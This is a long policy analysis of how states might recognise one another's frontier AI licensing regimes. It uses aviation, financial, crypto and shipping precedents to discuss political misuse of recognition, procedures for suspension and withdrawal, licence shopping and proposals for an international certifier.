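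Quaglia (2015), in *The Politics of ‘Third Country Equivalence’ in Post-Crisis Financial Services Regulation*, argues that the EU adopted equivalence after the global financial crisis both to restore financial stability and to keep its own financial industry competitive. These aims conflict because strict conditions keep out foreign risk but can also cut European banks off from useful foreign services and provoke other countries into excluding them. Quaglia adds that this trade-off is especially difficult for the EU because there are competing approaches to regulation within it.

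### Why favouring allies is more dangerous than refusing rivals

The EU's Court of Justice struck down two data agreements with the United States, which are the clearest examples of a host approving a partner that did not meet its standards. Such approvals are hard to detect because those best placed to object, including the companies and both governments, are usually satisfied with them.

In a hypothetical example of the damage political decisions can do, a host country assesses 60 foreign AI regimes, 30 strong and 30 weak, and its experts judge 90% of each group correctly. Ministers then decide 20 of the cases, 10 strong and 10 weak, on political grounds alone.

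| Who decides | Strong regimes approved | Weak regimes approved | Share of approved regimes that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts decide all 60 | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Ministers refuse 20 rivals | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Ministers approve 20 allies | 28 | 12 | 70% |

Refusing rivals excludes nine more strong regimes, which hurts trade, but approvals remain as reliable as before. Approving allies lets in four times as many weak regimes. A third country that copied the host's approvals to save itself work would also accept those weak regimes.

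### The case for political discretion, and its limits

Recognition exposes a country to foreign risk. If a foreign clearing house fails, for example, European banks may lose money, and European governments have no direct control over the foreign law or supervisor that allowed the failure. Elected officials can reasonably say that they should be free to refuse that risk without proving in court that a foreign regulator will fail. Foreign policy can also affect safety directly, because a host country depends on the home regulator to report problems quickly, and a hostile government might forbid it to do so.

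These arguments justify refusing recognition for reasons connected to the risk, including doubts about whether a foreign government will cooperate. They do not justify using stock exchange rules to obtain a treaty about farm products, or a safety certificate to settle a trade dispute. They give even less support to recognizing an ally's weak regime, since the host would then be accepting the risk that its discretion is meant to help it avoid.

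Using recognition decisions for political ends also makes later, genuine decisions less credible. If the FAA had grounded Bombardier jets over Gulfstream's applications, Canadians would have had good reason to doubt its next warning about a Canadian aircraft, even if the warning was correct. Airline officials told Khaleej Times that decertifying aircraft for economic reasons would give other countries a powerful weapon and could endanger the whole aviation system.

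### Which remedies would have helped

Publishing the technical findings would have helped most in Canada. If Transport Canada had released its analysis of the icing problem before and after the threat, outsiders could have seen whether its standard had changed. Fliegerfaust recommends that the regulator publish the scope of any objection and the evidence needed to resolve it. Publication would have done little for Switzerland, because the Commission had already publicly found the Swiss exchanges equivalent and still let the decision lapse.

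A duty to give reasons has a similar weakness, because a government can openly give a political reason, as the Commission did when it cited the stalled treaty. A law that lists the permitted reasons is stronger, and the American statute on aircraft certificates does roughly this by requiring a finding about safety. De Houwer and De Smet point out that the Commission has never used its power to publish its criteria for clearing house decisions.

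Deadlines would make it harder to hide a political delay. The FAA certified the G500 in 2018 but Canada did not until 2026, which left years for accusations of protectionism. But a missed deadline should not lead to automatic approval, particularly for a frontier AI model. Instead, the host could be required to publish the questions still open and say who has to answer them.

How much a court can review depends on the law it applies. De Houwer and De Smet find that companies can hardly challenge the Commission's equivalence decisions, because they must show that a decision directly concerns them and the Commission has wide discretion. A court reviewing an FAA revocation would at least have evidence of danger to examine. But courts normally cannot review a threat until an agency acts on it, and the threat may have succeeded by then.

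Arbitration between states could help where a treaty limits the grounds for refusal, but it would probably be too slow for AI. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges, so a state that loses a case can stall it by appealing. The United Kingdom and Switzerland recognise each other's wholesale financial regulation under a treaty, the Berne Financial Services Agreement, which also provides for structured cooperation between their supervisors. Loyens & Loeff consider this a stable and predictable basis for market access. Recognition under a treaty should be harder to use as leverage than a decision that one side can let expire.

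For AI, the most useful safeguard would be to separate the technical finding from the political decision. An expert body would publish its assessment of the foreign regime. Ministers could refuse recognition for reasons listed in the law, but they could not grant it against the experts' advice. This would prevent the more dangerous mistake in the example above, as long as ministers could not pressure the experts. It would not have saved Swiss equivalence.

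### Chips, China and European digital rules

The United States has more leverage in AI than it had over Canadian aircraft, because American companies design most of the chips that train and run frontier models. The law also restrains it less, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports for foreign policy reasons and exempts those decisions from most ordinary court review. The Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, and all three bills before Congress would place the AI regulator in that department. One cabinet member could then oversee the approval of a model, decide which countries receive it and control exports of the chips those countries need to test it.

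The United States has already linked chip exports to other countries' digital rules. In August 2025, President Trump threatened countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory with tariffs and chip export restrictions. In December 2025, the US trade representative's office named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that could face retaliation over EU rules.

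Suppose the EU had a licensing law and would recognise American licences only if developers also tested their models for help with pathogens. The United States might respond by delaying chip exports to Europe. If the Commission then dropped the test, the public would see an ordinary approval and have no way to know what had changed, much as with the Gulfstream G700 and G800. Unlike most countries, the EU could threaten something comparable in return, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

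Rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder to tell when a refusal is political, because some of the security concerns are real. Each government has reason to fear that the other's regulator would hide a model's dangerous abilities if that country's intelligence agencies found them useful. Other countries would face pressure from both governments. For example, the United States might allow chip exports to Indonesia only if Indonesia refused to recognise Chinese licences, and Indonesia might then describe its refusal as a safety decision.

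Outsiders could check that claim more easily for some models than for others. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so Indonesian evaluators could download one and test it without China's cooperation. If Indonesia called such a model dangerous, it should be able to produce the test results. But Indonesia might reasonably refuse a model that runs only on servers in China, on the ground that outsiders could not examine it or confirm which version customers were using.

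A government can do nearly as much damage by reviewing a model slowly as by rejecting it, because six months, the length of the last Swiss extension, is a large part of a frontier model's commercial life. Host regulators could make unequal delays easier to detect by publishing the review time for each application, broken down by home state. The averages would be rough because there are so few frontier developers, but a regulator that regularly took 30 days to review an ally's models and 150 to review similar ones from a rival would have to explain the difference.

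## How recognition is suspended, expires or is withdrawn

Recognition can end on a date fixed years in advance or immediately, as when the Court of Justice annulled the Privacy Shield. Either way, the host state must decide what happens to the approvals it has already accepted. Aviation agreements generally leave them valid. That is reasonable for an aircraft that has flown safely for years, but much less reasonable for an AI model that a foreign regulator approved using a faulty test.

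### Suspension and termination under the aviation agreement

The US-EU Safety Agreement separates action against a dangerous product from action against the other side's regulator. EASA grounded the 737 MAX, as Article 15 allows, but kept working with the FAA under the rest of the agreement.

Suspending recognition because of lost confidence in the other regulator takes longer. According to the FAA's working copy of the agreement, either side may request consultations, which must begin within 45 days (Article 17). The agencies first try to settle a technical dispute themselves, and either may then refer it to the joint oversight board. If consultations fail, either side can suspend its acceptance of the disputed approvals by giving written notice with reasons (Article 18). The suspension starts 30 days after the notice, or 75 days after the request for consultations if they begin on the last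 permitted day and fail at once. The two sides can lift a suspension immediately by exchanging letters.

Either side can also terminate the whole agreement on 60 days' notice without giving a reason (Article 19). It can terminate a single annex instead, and the two sides must then consult on preserving the rest.

Neither suspension nor termination cancels earlier approvals. A European airline that bought an American aircraft can keep flying it, but EASA can still ground that type of aircraft if it turns out to be unsafe.

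An AI agreement should separate product safety from confidence in the regulator in the same way. If an American model started helping people make pathogens, Canada would need to block it the same day, even if it had no complaint about the American regulator, which might have found the problem itself. But the 15 days that Article 15 allows for informing the other government would be too long, and one day more suitable, because the same model would probably be running in both countries.

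The aviation rule on old approvals works partly because EASA issues its own certificate after relying on the FAA's work. If Canada issued no licence and treated a model's American licence as sufficient, ending recognition would remove the model's only legal basis in Canada. The agreement would therefore have to specify what happens to models already on sale.

### When the host changes its own rules

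A foreign regime can lose recognition without getting any weaker. In 2019 the EU, which had tightened its rules on credit ratings, withdrew its recognition of the regimes in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. According to the European Commission, the five countries had decided that too little business was at stake to justify changing their laws to match. Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States kept their recognition.

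The Commission warned the five governments directly, gave them a chance to respond and published its drafts for four weeks of comment. EU law required little of this. *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation* (Deslandes, Dias and Magnus, 2019), an analysis for the European Parliament, found that the equivalence laws set no specific procedure for reviewing or amending decisions. A foreign country's protection against sudden withdrawal therefore depends largely on the Commission's practice.

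In AI, changes to the host's rules would probably be the most common reason for ending recognition, because tests go out of date quickly. Article 15 of the Safety Agreement lets each side change its rules even if consultations fail, and AI regulators would want the same freedom. But if every new Canadian test cancelled recognition of foreign regulators that had not yet adopted it, recognition would rarely be in force. Canada could instead give those regulators 90 days to adopt the test, and in the meantime run it itself and continue to accept the rest of their work.

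### Freezing new services: US aviation safety ratings

The FAA rates foreign aviation authorities on whether they supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. It puts authorities that meet the standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. In its early assessments, the FAA found that two-thirds of the authorities it examined did not meet the standards.

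The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but not add new ones (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021). American airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own names on Mexican-operated flights, and the FAA increased its scrutiny of Mexican flights to the United States. Costa Rica had faced a similar freeze from May 2019 (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Upgrades Costa Rica’s Safety Assessment Rating*).

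Mexico regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023, nearly 28 months after the downgrade. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) describes how American experts visited several times to help the Mexican authority fix the problems. A freeze like this is easier to impose than a ban because it puts pressure on a government without stranding passengers, but it also lets poorly supervised airlines keep flying.

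A freeze on AI approvals would stop the newest models, which are usually the most capable and so should worry a host most. A strict freeze could also keep customers on an older version when the developer has a new one that resists misuse better. The host should let through changes that only tighten safeguards and check afterwards that they do nothing else.

The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed giving an earlier warning by putting an asterisk beside a Category 1 country's rating once the FAA had notified that country of a reassessment prompted by possible safety problems. The asterisk would not mean that the FAA had found a fault. If the FAA did find one, it would provide written findings, wait at least 15 days before a final discussion, and seek to start that discussion within 90 days. It would then downgrade the country if the fault remained.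 The FAA could still change a rating immediately.

The same proposal would remove inactive countries from the list after two years instead of four, because an old Category 1 rating can give travellers a false sense of safety. An AI regulator's record would go out of date even faster, so a host should not rely on a regulator that last evaluated a frontier model two years ago.

### India's clearing houses and the loss of information

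The EU can withdraw recognition from an individual foreign clearing house even if it still considers the home country's rules equivalent. Under the rules published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, grounds for withdrawal include serious and systematic breaches, a foreign authority's failure to cooperate, and the end of the country's equivalence decision. ESMA can give a clearing house up to a year to correct breaches. It can also limit the withdrawal to one service and allow up to two years for the market to adapt.

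In October 2022, ESMA (2022) announced that it would withdraw recognition from six Indian clearing houses because it had no cooperation agreements with their supervisors. The Reserve Bank of India objected that it would be extraterritorial for European authorities to audit and penalise Indian clearing houses, according to Informist's *ESMA RBI ink MoU to enable recognition of Indian clearing corps*. ESMA delayed the withdrawal until 30 April 2023 to give European firms time to adapt.

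Six months was not enough for some banks. ESMA's *Decision of AMF/ACPR and BaFin regarding actions relating to their domestic participants* (2023) explains that French and German regulators decided not to prioritise enforcement against banks that were still using the Indian clearing houses while carrying out their plans to adapt. A longer deadline would have been fairer, because a deadline that regulators don't enforce puts the firms that meet it at a disadvantage.

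After signing an agreement with the Reserve Bank, ESMA again recognised one of the six, the Clearing Corporation of India, from 30 June 2026 (ESMA, 2026). In September it signed a similar agreement with India's securities regulator, which supervises three of the others.

ESMA had no reliable way to learn if the clearing houses became riskier, though it had not found that they had. A host state that stopped receiving a foreign AI regulator's incident reports would be in the same position, so it should agree on access to those reports before its businesses come to depend on recognition.

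The table compares the ways recognition can end, including the expiry of EU equivalence decisions, which is how Swiss stock exchanges lost their recognition.

| How recognition ends | Trigger | Who decides | Notice | Effect on existing approvals or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation agreement: immediate measure | A danger to safety | Either side | None; it informs the other within 15 days | The host can stop use of the product |
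| Aviation agreement: suspension | A dispute that consultations did not settle | Either side | 30 days | Approvals stay valid |
| Aviation agreement: termination | No reason required | Either side | 60 days | Approvals stay valid |
| US aviation safety rating: downgrade | Foreign supervision below ICAO standards | The FAA | Final talks before a downgrade, under the 2024 proposal | Existing services continue |
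| EU credit rating decisions: repeal | Foreign rules no longer meet tightened EU rules | The European Commission | A direct warning and four weeks of comment in 2019 | A transition period is possible |
| Foreign clearing houses in the EU: withdrawal | Serious breaches, lack of cooperation or loss of equivalence | ESMA | Up to two years to adapt | Access ends, sometimes for one service only |
| EU equivalence decisions: expiry | The end date passes | The Commission, by not renewing | Known from the start | Access that depends on the decision ends |
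| EU adequacy decisions: annulment | The decision was unlawful | The Court of Justice | None in Schrems II | Transfers need another legal basis at once |

### Why the EU keeps extending recognition of British clearing houses

An expiry date should make a host reconsider whether to continue recognition, but the EU has extended its recognition of British clearing houses twice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) reports that a single British clearing house handles more than 90% of the central clearing of privately traded euro interest rate derivatives. In September 2020, the Commission found the British rules equivalent until June 2022, and it later extended recognition to June 2025 and then to 30 June 2028.

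The Commission set the time limits mainly because it wanted European firms to depend less on London but feared the disruption if they lost access suddenly. The quality of British regulation was a lesser concern, since the UK had copied the EU's rules into its own law. Each extension gave the EU more time to build up clearing at home.

ESMA (2021) assessed what would happen if the EU ended recognition. It found that existing rules might not fully control the risks that three British clearing services pose to EU financial stability, but concluded that the costs of derecognising them would outweigh the benefits. According to estimates in a redacted ESMA report, derecognition would raise margin, the deposit that covers possible losses, by between 16% and 76%.

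Margin would rise because a clearing house requires less when a bank's positions offset each other, so moving only part of the bank's business can be expensive. In an invented and unusually stark example, one contract would lose €10 million if interest rates rose and another would gain €8 million, with the gains and losses reversed if rates fell. A clearing house that held both contracts would need margin for a net loss of €2 million. If the bank had to move one contract to Frankfurt, the two clearing houses would need €18 million between them.

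The Commission may revoke its equivalence decision for UK clearing houses at any time, but doing so would immediately hurt European banks. The financial industry had asked for equivalence without a time limit, according to PostTrade 360's *EU's extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated mostly*. A European Parliament committee warned that the extension could weaken efforts to reduce reliance on London. The concern is sound, because banks that expect another extension have little reason to pay for an alternative.

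The EU has since tried to reduce this dependence by requiring the firms concerned to keep active accounts at EU clearing houses and to clear a representative part of certain contracts there. Jakubowski (2026), in *EU clearing shift accelerates under EMIR 3.0, BNP Paribas says*, reported that BNP Paribas had seen a significant shift towards EU clearing houses. That is only one bank's account, but if the shift continues, the Commission could have a more realistic choice in 2028 than it had in 2022 or 2025.

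A state whose hospitals, banks and software companies relied on a few American models could set an end date for its recognition of American licences, but everyone would expect an extension. The American regulator could then become careless without much fear of losing recognition.

The host could make its end date credible by copying the active account rule and requiring essential services to run part of their work on a second model. That model would need a licence from the host or another recognised state, because otherwise the end of American recognition would remove both models. For many tasks, changing models is probably easier than moving derivatives, because customers do not have offsetting positions that tie them to one supplier. They would still have to retest their software and might get worse results. The expense would be justified for a hospital but not for an advertising agency.

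### What a host can withdraw from a model already in use

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access quickly, as Anthropic did after the American export controls of June 2026. Some users could get around a national block by routing their traffic through another country, but most businesses would probably comply.

The developer can also restrict a hosted model without shutting it down, for example by switching off its ability to run code or limiting sensitive functions to vetted customers. The host could therefore withdraw approval for one use, much as ESMA can withdraw recognition for one clearing service.

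A host can forbid companies in its territory to sell access to a model and order businesses to stop using it, but nobody can recall weights that criminals have already downloaded. Suppose criminals successfully misuse a model once a week, and a regulator discovers the problem after ten weeks and acts a week later. If the model runs only on a company's servers and the block works, there are 11 incidents. If the model is downloadable and the criminals ignore the order, there are 52 in the first year. A host can't rely on withdrawal to correct a mistake with a downloadable model, so it should require stronger evidence before it recognises an approval, including tests with the safeguards removed.

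The host should decide how to treat existing approvals according to where the defect lies. If a model has a flaw that the home regulator could not reasonably have found, the host should restrict that model but keep recognising the regulator's other decisions.

If the home regulator used a faulty test, every model that passed it is in doubt, including those that have caused no trouble. Leaving all their approvals valid, as the aviation agreement does, would be a mistake, but cancelling them all at once could shut down many services that are probably safe. The host could retest the most capable models first and limit their riskiest functions until it has the results.

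The home government may stop passing on incident reports even though the models and tests are still sound. The host would then no longer hear about problems discovered later. The host could let existing approvals expire after a few months unless the developers agreed to report to it directly.

### A graduated schedule for frontier AI

The table combines parts of the aviation and financial arrangements into a possible schedule for ending recognition of a foreign AI regulator. The time limits are suggestions, and most are shorter than those in aviation because frontier models change faster than aircraft.

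| Step | Trigger | Who can start it | Notice | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A failed repeat test, a missing incident report or another sign of trouble | Staff at the host's AI regulator, or the home regulator | None | No change |
| Added conditions | A gap that extra tests or limits on use can cover | The host's AI regulator, with written reasons | 7 days | Stay available if they meet the conditions |
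| Freeze on new approvals | Serious doubts about the home regulator's methods, or an alert still open after 30 days | The head of the host's AI regulator; automatic after 30 days | 7 days | Stay available and can receive safety fixes |
| Suspension | Evidence that the home regulator's approvals are unreliable, or loss of access to incident reports | The board of the host's AI regulator, after a published expert assessment | 30 days | The host reviews them, starting with the most capable |
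| Termination | No adequate repair within a year of suspension | Ministers, after a published expert assessment | 60 days, then up to a year to switch | Must leave the market by the end of that year unless the host has licensed them itself |

The host's regulator should also be able to block a single dangerous model immediately, and to skip some of these steps if the evidence against the home regulator is strong enough. If investigators found that the home regulator had invented test results, for instance, an alert and 30 days of discussion would waste time.

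The early steps should be easy to start, because staff who needed a minister's permission to issue an alert would probably wait for stronger evidence and issue it late. False alarms still do harm. Bombardier's shares, for example, fell after a mere threat. Like the FAA's proposed asterisk, an alert should make clear that the regulator has not reached a conclusion. It should also leave out technical details that would help someone exploit a flaw.

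The home regulator should be able to raise an alert about its own work, but it will hesitate if admitting a mistake leads straight to suspension. The agreement could guarantee that a problem reported within three days will lead at most to added conditions while both sides investigate. The host should still be able to block a dangerous model.

Terminating recognition can disrupt much of an economy and damage relations with an ally, so elected ministers should decide whether to do it. Because ministers may do nothing in order to protect the ally, the freeze should start automatically after 30 days unless the regulator closes the alert and publishes its reasons.

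Each order should list what the home regulator must do to regain recognition. The FAA's 2024 proposal would give a downgraded country an outline for a corrective action plan. An AI regulator that had replaced a faulty test could ask the host to repeat the new test on a few models. That could take weeks rather than the 28 months Mexico needed, though rebuilding an understaffed regulator would take much longer.

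### Giving users time to switch

The time users get to switch to another model should depend on the danger. If recognition ended only because the home regulator had stopped cooperating, a hospital could reasonably keep using the model to summarise patients' notes for another year. If the model gave substantial help with making pathogens, its usefulness to hospitals would not justify leaving it open to everyone for that long. The host might instead let the developer run a restricted service for hospitals, with no general chat function and close monitoring of requests.

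Developers could make switching easier by keeping the previous licensed version available for several months after each release. This would help if the new version introduced the flaw, but not if both versions have it or the home regulator tested both badly.

The host could also require essential services to practise switching to another approved model once a year. A hospital would run its usual tasks on the other model for a day, compare the results, and fix whatever stopped working. Without that practice, hospitals could easily need extra time when recognition ended, as the French and German banks did after six months' notice.

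## Many recognition agreements, or one certifier of national regimes

A state that recognises foreign licences has to assess each foreign regime, keep checking it, and be ready to stop relying on it. An AI regulator could probably manage this with one or two partners. The work grows quickly as more states license models, so some researchers and governments want a common body to do part of it.

### The arithmetic of pairs

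Suppose ten states license frontier models and each wants the other nine to accept its licences. They would need 45 bilateral agreements, one for each pair of states (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If they made one-way equivalence decisions instead, each would judge nine foreign regimes, for a total of 90 decisions. A common body that assessed each regime once would issue ten certifications.

| States | Bilateral agreements | One-way decisions | Certifications by a common body | One-way decisions if only three states have developers |
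|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 10 | 27 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 20 | 57 |

The ten states could sign a single treaty instead of 45 separate ones. But each government would still have to decide whether to trust each of the nine foreign regulators, so the 90 judgements would remain unless the states delegated them to someone else.

The last column is more realistic for frontier AI. A host needs to judge a foreign regime only if a developer there has a model to sell, and American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. If three of the ten states had frontier developers, the hosts would make 27 decisions and a common body would make three. The body would still save a lot of work, particularly if AI changed so fast that every regime needed a new assessment each year.

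A common certifier also concentrates mistakes. Suppose a regime is weak, and each of nine hosts has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting it. On average 1.8 hosts accept it, and the others' refusals serve as a warning. If all nine rely on one certifier with the same 20% chance of error, the average is still 1.8, but either all nine accept the regime or none does. The members should therefore spend part of their savings on a better assessment. Nine separate assessments at $1 million each would cost $9 million, while a certifier with $3 million could send a much stronger team than any one host could afford.

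### The proposal for an International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed such a certifier, the International AI Organization (IAIO), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would certify states, not companies or models, after checking whether their oversight of AI developers meets an agreed international minimum.

Members would enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised AI chips to those states. The IAIO could eventually make these trade laws a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. Sanctions usually fail because governments cannot agree to impose them, but Trager and colleagues argue that this rule would make sanctions the default, which governments would have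 to act together to avoid.

Suppose Brazil joins and the IAIO certifies its AI regulator. Brazilian developers can then sell in every member state. If Brazil later stops enforcing its rules and loses its certificate, its developers lose access to all those markets at once. Under separate bilateral agreements, each partner would have to notice the problem and act on it, and Brazil could put pressure on them one at a time.

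National regulators would still apply the standards and deal with developers. Trager and colleagues contrast this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose own staff inspect nuclear sites. States with leading developers might accept the IAIO more readily than an agency of that kind, because its inspectors would examine national regulators and would not need the developers' secrets. A state without enough expertise could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

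The proposal borrows from three existing bodies. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, audits how states supervise aviation, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, also evaluates whether authorities apply their rules in practice. An AI certifier would need to evaluate this too, since Basel-style grades cover only the rules.

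A common minimum standard can help even states that distrust each other. Chinese law accepts foreign flight crew licences if the issuing state's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum standards. A host state could similarly accept a rival's AI licences because a third party had checked them, which would be easier to defend at home than trusting the rival.

Countries would still make their own judgements under certification. Many add their own requirements on top of ICAO standards. In 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian airport where the plane had taken off. An AI host would want the same freedom to act on a danger without waiting for the certifier.

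Trager and colleagues' scheme depends on enough international agreement about minimum standards, and there is little so far, since the frontier AI rules that CSIS compared set no common limit on danger. The import ban would also be hard to apply. If a Kenyan company used an uncertified model to write part of its accounting software, nobody could tell from the finished program. Members could more easily ban direct access to models from uncertified states without restricting other products.

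The proposal is also limited to civilian AI, which excludes systems that governments build for military or intelligence use. That limit is hard to apply to the current American framework, because an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, decides which civilian models the framework covers. To certify the United States, the IAIO would have to examine part of the agency's work, and the agency would almost certainly refuse.

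### How licence shopping lowers the standard

Certification matters most if members then accept one another's licences automatically. Suppose nine of ten states refuse any model that raises a novice's success rate at a dangerous laboratory task above 20%, and the tenth allows up to 40%. If every licence is valid everywhere, a developer whose model raises the rate to 35% can get a licence from the tenth state and sell in all ten. The effective limit for the whole group is then 40%.

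Licence shopping can work even if all the regulators are equally strict. Suppose ten regulators each have an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. A developer that needs all ten approvals has almost no chance of getting a flawed model through. But if one approval is enough and the developer can keep applying after each refusal, the chance that at least one regulator misses the flaw is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The group should therefore make developers disclose every earlier application and refusal, and bar them from applying elsewhere until they have fixed the problem.

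A developer may have good reasons to prefer a foreign regulator, which might be faster because it has better staff. Competition between regulators could also push slow agencies to improve. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a regulator is fast because it is efficient or because it is careless.

### Crypto licences in the EU

The EU has run into this difficulty with crypto-assets. Since the end of 2024, a company with a crypto licence from one member state has been able to serve customers in all of them. Malta licensed some large exchanges within about a month.

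In July 2025, ESMA published a review of how Malta had licensed one unnamed company. It found that Malta's regulator had adequate staff and expertise but had granted the licence while some material issues were unresolved. ESMA concluded that the authorisation only partially met its expectations and told the regulator to revisit those issues.

In September 2025, the French, Italian and Austrian regulators complained that national authorities were applying the crypto rules very differently. They asked that ESMA supervise the most important companies directly. The head of the French regulator also raised the possibility of refusing to honour licences from other member states, while admitting that this would be legally complicated. Malta's regulator opposed central supervision, which it thought would add bureaucracy. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that ESMA supervise crypto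 companies directly.

The review of a single licence does not prove that companies chose Malta because it was lenient. Malta had regulated crypto businesses since 2018, so some of its speed may have come from experience. France and Italy would also like more of these companies to settle within their borders.

Still, the case is a warning for AI because all the member states were applying the same EU regulation. Common minimum standards prevent a state from passing a lenient law, but it can still apply a strict law leniently. AI regulators would have more room to be lenient than crypto regulators because they have fewer settled ways to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

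### How ports limit the harm from lax ship registers

Shipowners have been choosing their regulators for much longer. An owner can register a ship in a country that has little connection to either of them, such as Panama or Liberia. That country, called the flag state, is then responsible for ensuring that the ship meets international safety rules. Flag states earn fees from registration, so they have a reason not to be too demanding.

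Foreign ports limit the damage because their officials can board a visiting ship, check it against the international rules, and detain it until the owner makes repairs. Trager and colleagues point out that foreign ports may also refuse or detain ships whose flag state falls out of compliance with key IMO standards. The IMO has no enforcement powers, but its audits inform these national decisions.

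Ports also share the work of inspecting ships. Under the Paris Memorandum, which covers much of Europe and Canada, officials normally inspect high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ones every two or three years. A ship's risk rating depends partly on its flag state's record, so an owner who picks a poorly performing register can expect more inspections and delays, which offset some of the savings.

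Host states could create the same incentive for AI. If spot checks repeatedly found faults in models licensed by one home state, host states could test the next models it licensed more heavily. Developers would then have a commercial reason to prefer a regulator with a good record.

The comparison is also weaker because ports can inspect only some visits and rely on ships returning repeatedly, so a fault missed in Rotterdam may be found in Halifax, but a frontier model may be obsolete within months. If a host checks one licence in five at random and finds 80% of the flaws in the models it checks, an unsafe model has an 84% chance of getting through. Frontier models are few enough that the host should run a short test on every one.

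A port can also detain a ship, but a host state cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Host states therefore have to check a downloadable model before its release, and the home state would have to delay its licence until they had finished.

### Which remedies would work for AI

A short host check of every frontier model would probably do the most good for its cost, but the host needs power to act on what it finds. Under the EU's crypto rules, a host state with clear grounds to suspect irregularities must first notify the home state and ESMA, and can take its own measures only if the irregularities persist. This procedure may be tolerable when a company has weak conflict-of-interest rules, but it would be far too slow for a model that helps people make pathogens.

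Another remedy is to require developers to apply in the state where they develop the model, much as the US-EU aviation agreement does for aircraft manufacturers. The crypto rules are looser, requiring only that a company have its registered office and do some business in the state that licenses it. An international exchange can do this by setting up a subsidiary there.

It is hard to say where a frontier model was developed. The research team might work in London, the training run take place in Norway, and the parent company be in California. The best choice would probably be where most of the senior research and safety staff work, because they are harder to move than a registered office and the regulator needs to question them. The parent company's home is simpler to identify, but the regulator there might have no authority over the people who trained the model.

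This rule would stop developers from choosing a lenient regulator, but it would also make every host depend on the government with the most to gain from the developer's success. The FAA was the obvious regulator for the 737 MAX, but it still misunderstood part of the aircraft. If the state of development has no licensing law, the developer would have nowhere to apply, so hosts would need to agree on a substitute.

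Joint reviews deal with that conflict of interest more directly. The home regulator could examine each new frontier model with specialists from two other members, drawn by lot so that nobody could choose friendly reviewers. The reviewers would see the same evidence, and each would publish a conclusion. If one disagreed, hosts would be free to refuse the model. Requiring all three to agree would be safer in theory, but it would give a veto to any government that wanted to use the review in a trade dispute.

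Joint reviews are expensive and expose a developer's secrets to more people, so members should reserve them for models with substantially new abilities. The International Electrotechnical Commission oversees certification systems for electrical equipment. According to Trager and colleagues, its testing bodies review one another, and members may not repeat each other's tests. This ban prevents governments from using extra tests to obstruct trade, but AI regulators should not copy it, because they gain a lot from being able to rerun a test cheaply.

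### The September 2026 call and what followed

Governments have started to discuss a common body, but not one that would certify their national regimes. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September 2026 with signatures from leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and from the president of the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had joined.

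The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

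Such an institution could one day certify national regimes, but the signatories did not promise to recognise one another's approvals. They did say that countries in all regions should have access to trusted evaluation, which would help states that cannot test models themselves.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

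Three of the absentees, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a similar document seven weeks later. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone as signatories, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also committed to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities".

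That wording allows a government to adopt a foreign or international standard but does not require it to accept a foreign licence. A standard reporting format may be more useful in the short term. If British and Japanese evaluators reported the model version, settings and number of attempts in the same way, a third country could compare their results without negotiating anything.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc 2026). That article, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists fewer countries than the Dutch government does. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth. The criticism has merit, because the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and no penalty for signatories that ignore it.

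Other governments have continued to work in pairs. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their AI bodies plan to share good practice in testing and evaluation, and the ministers want more "interoperable" AI governance. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, but it could be a sensible first step towards recognition, because evaluators need to know each other's methods before they can rely on them.

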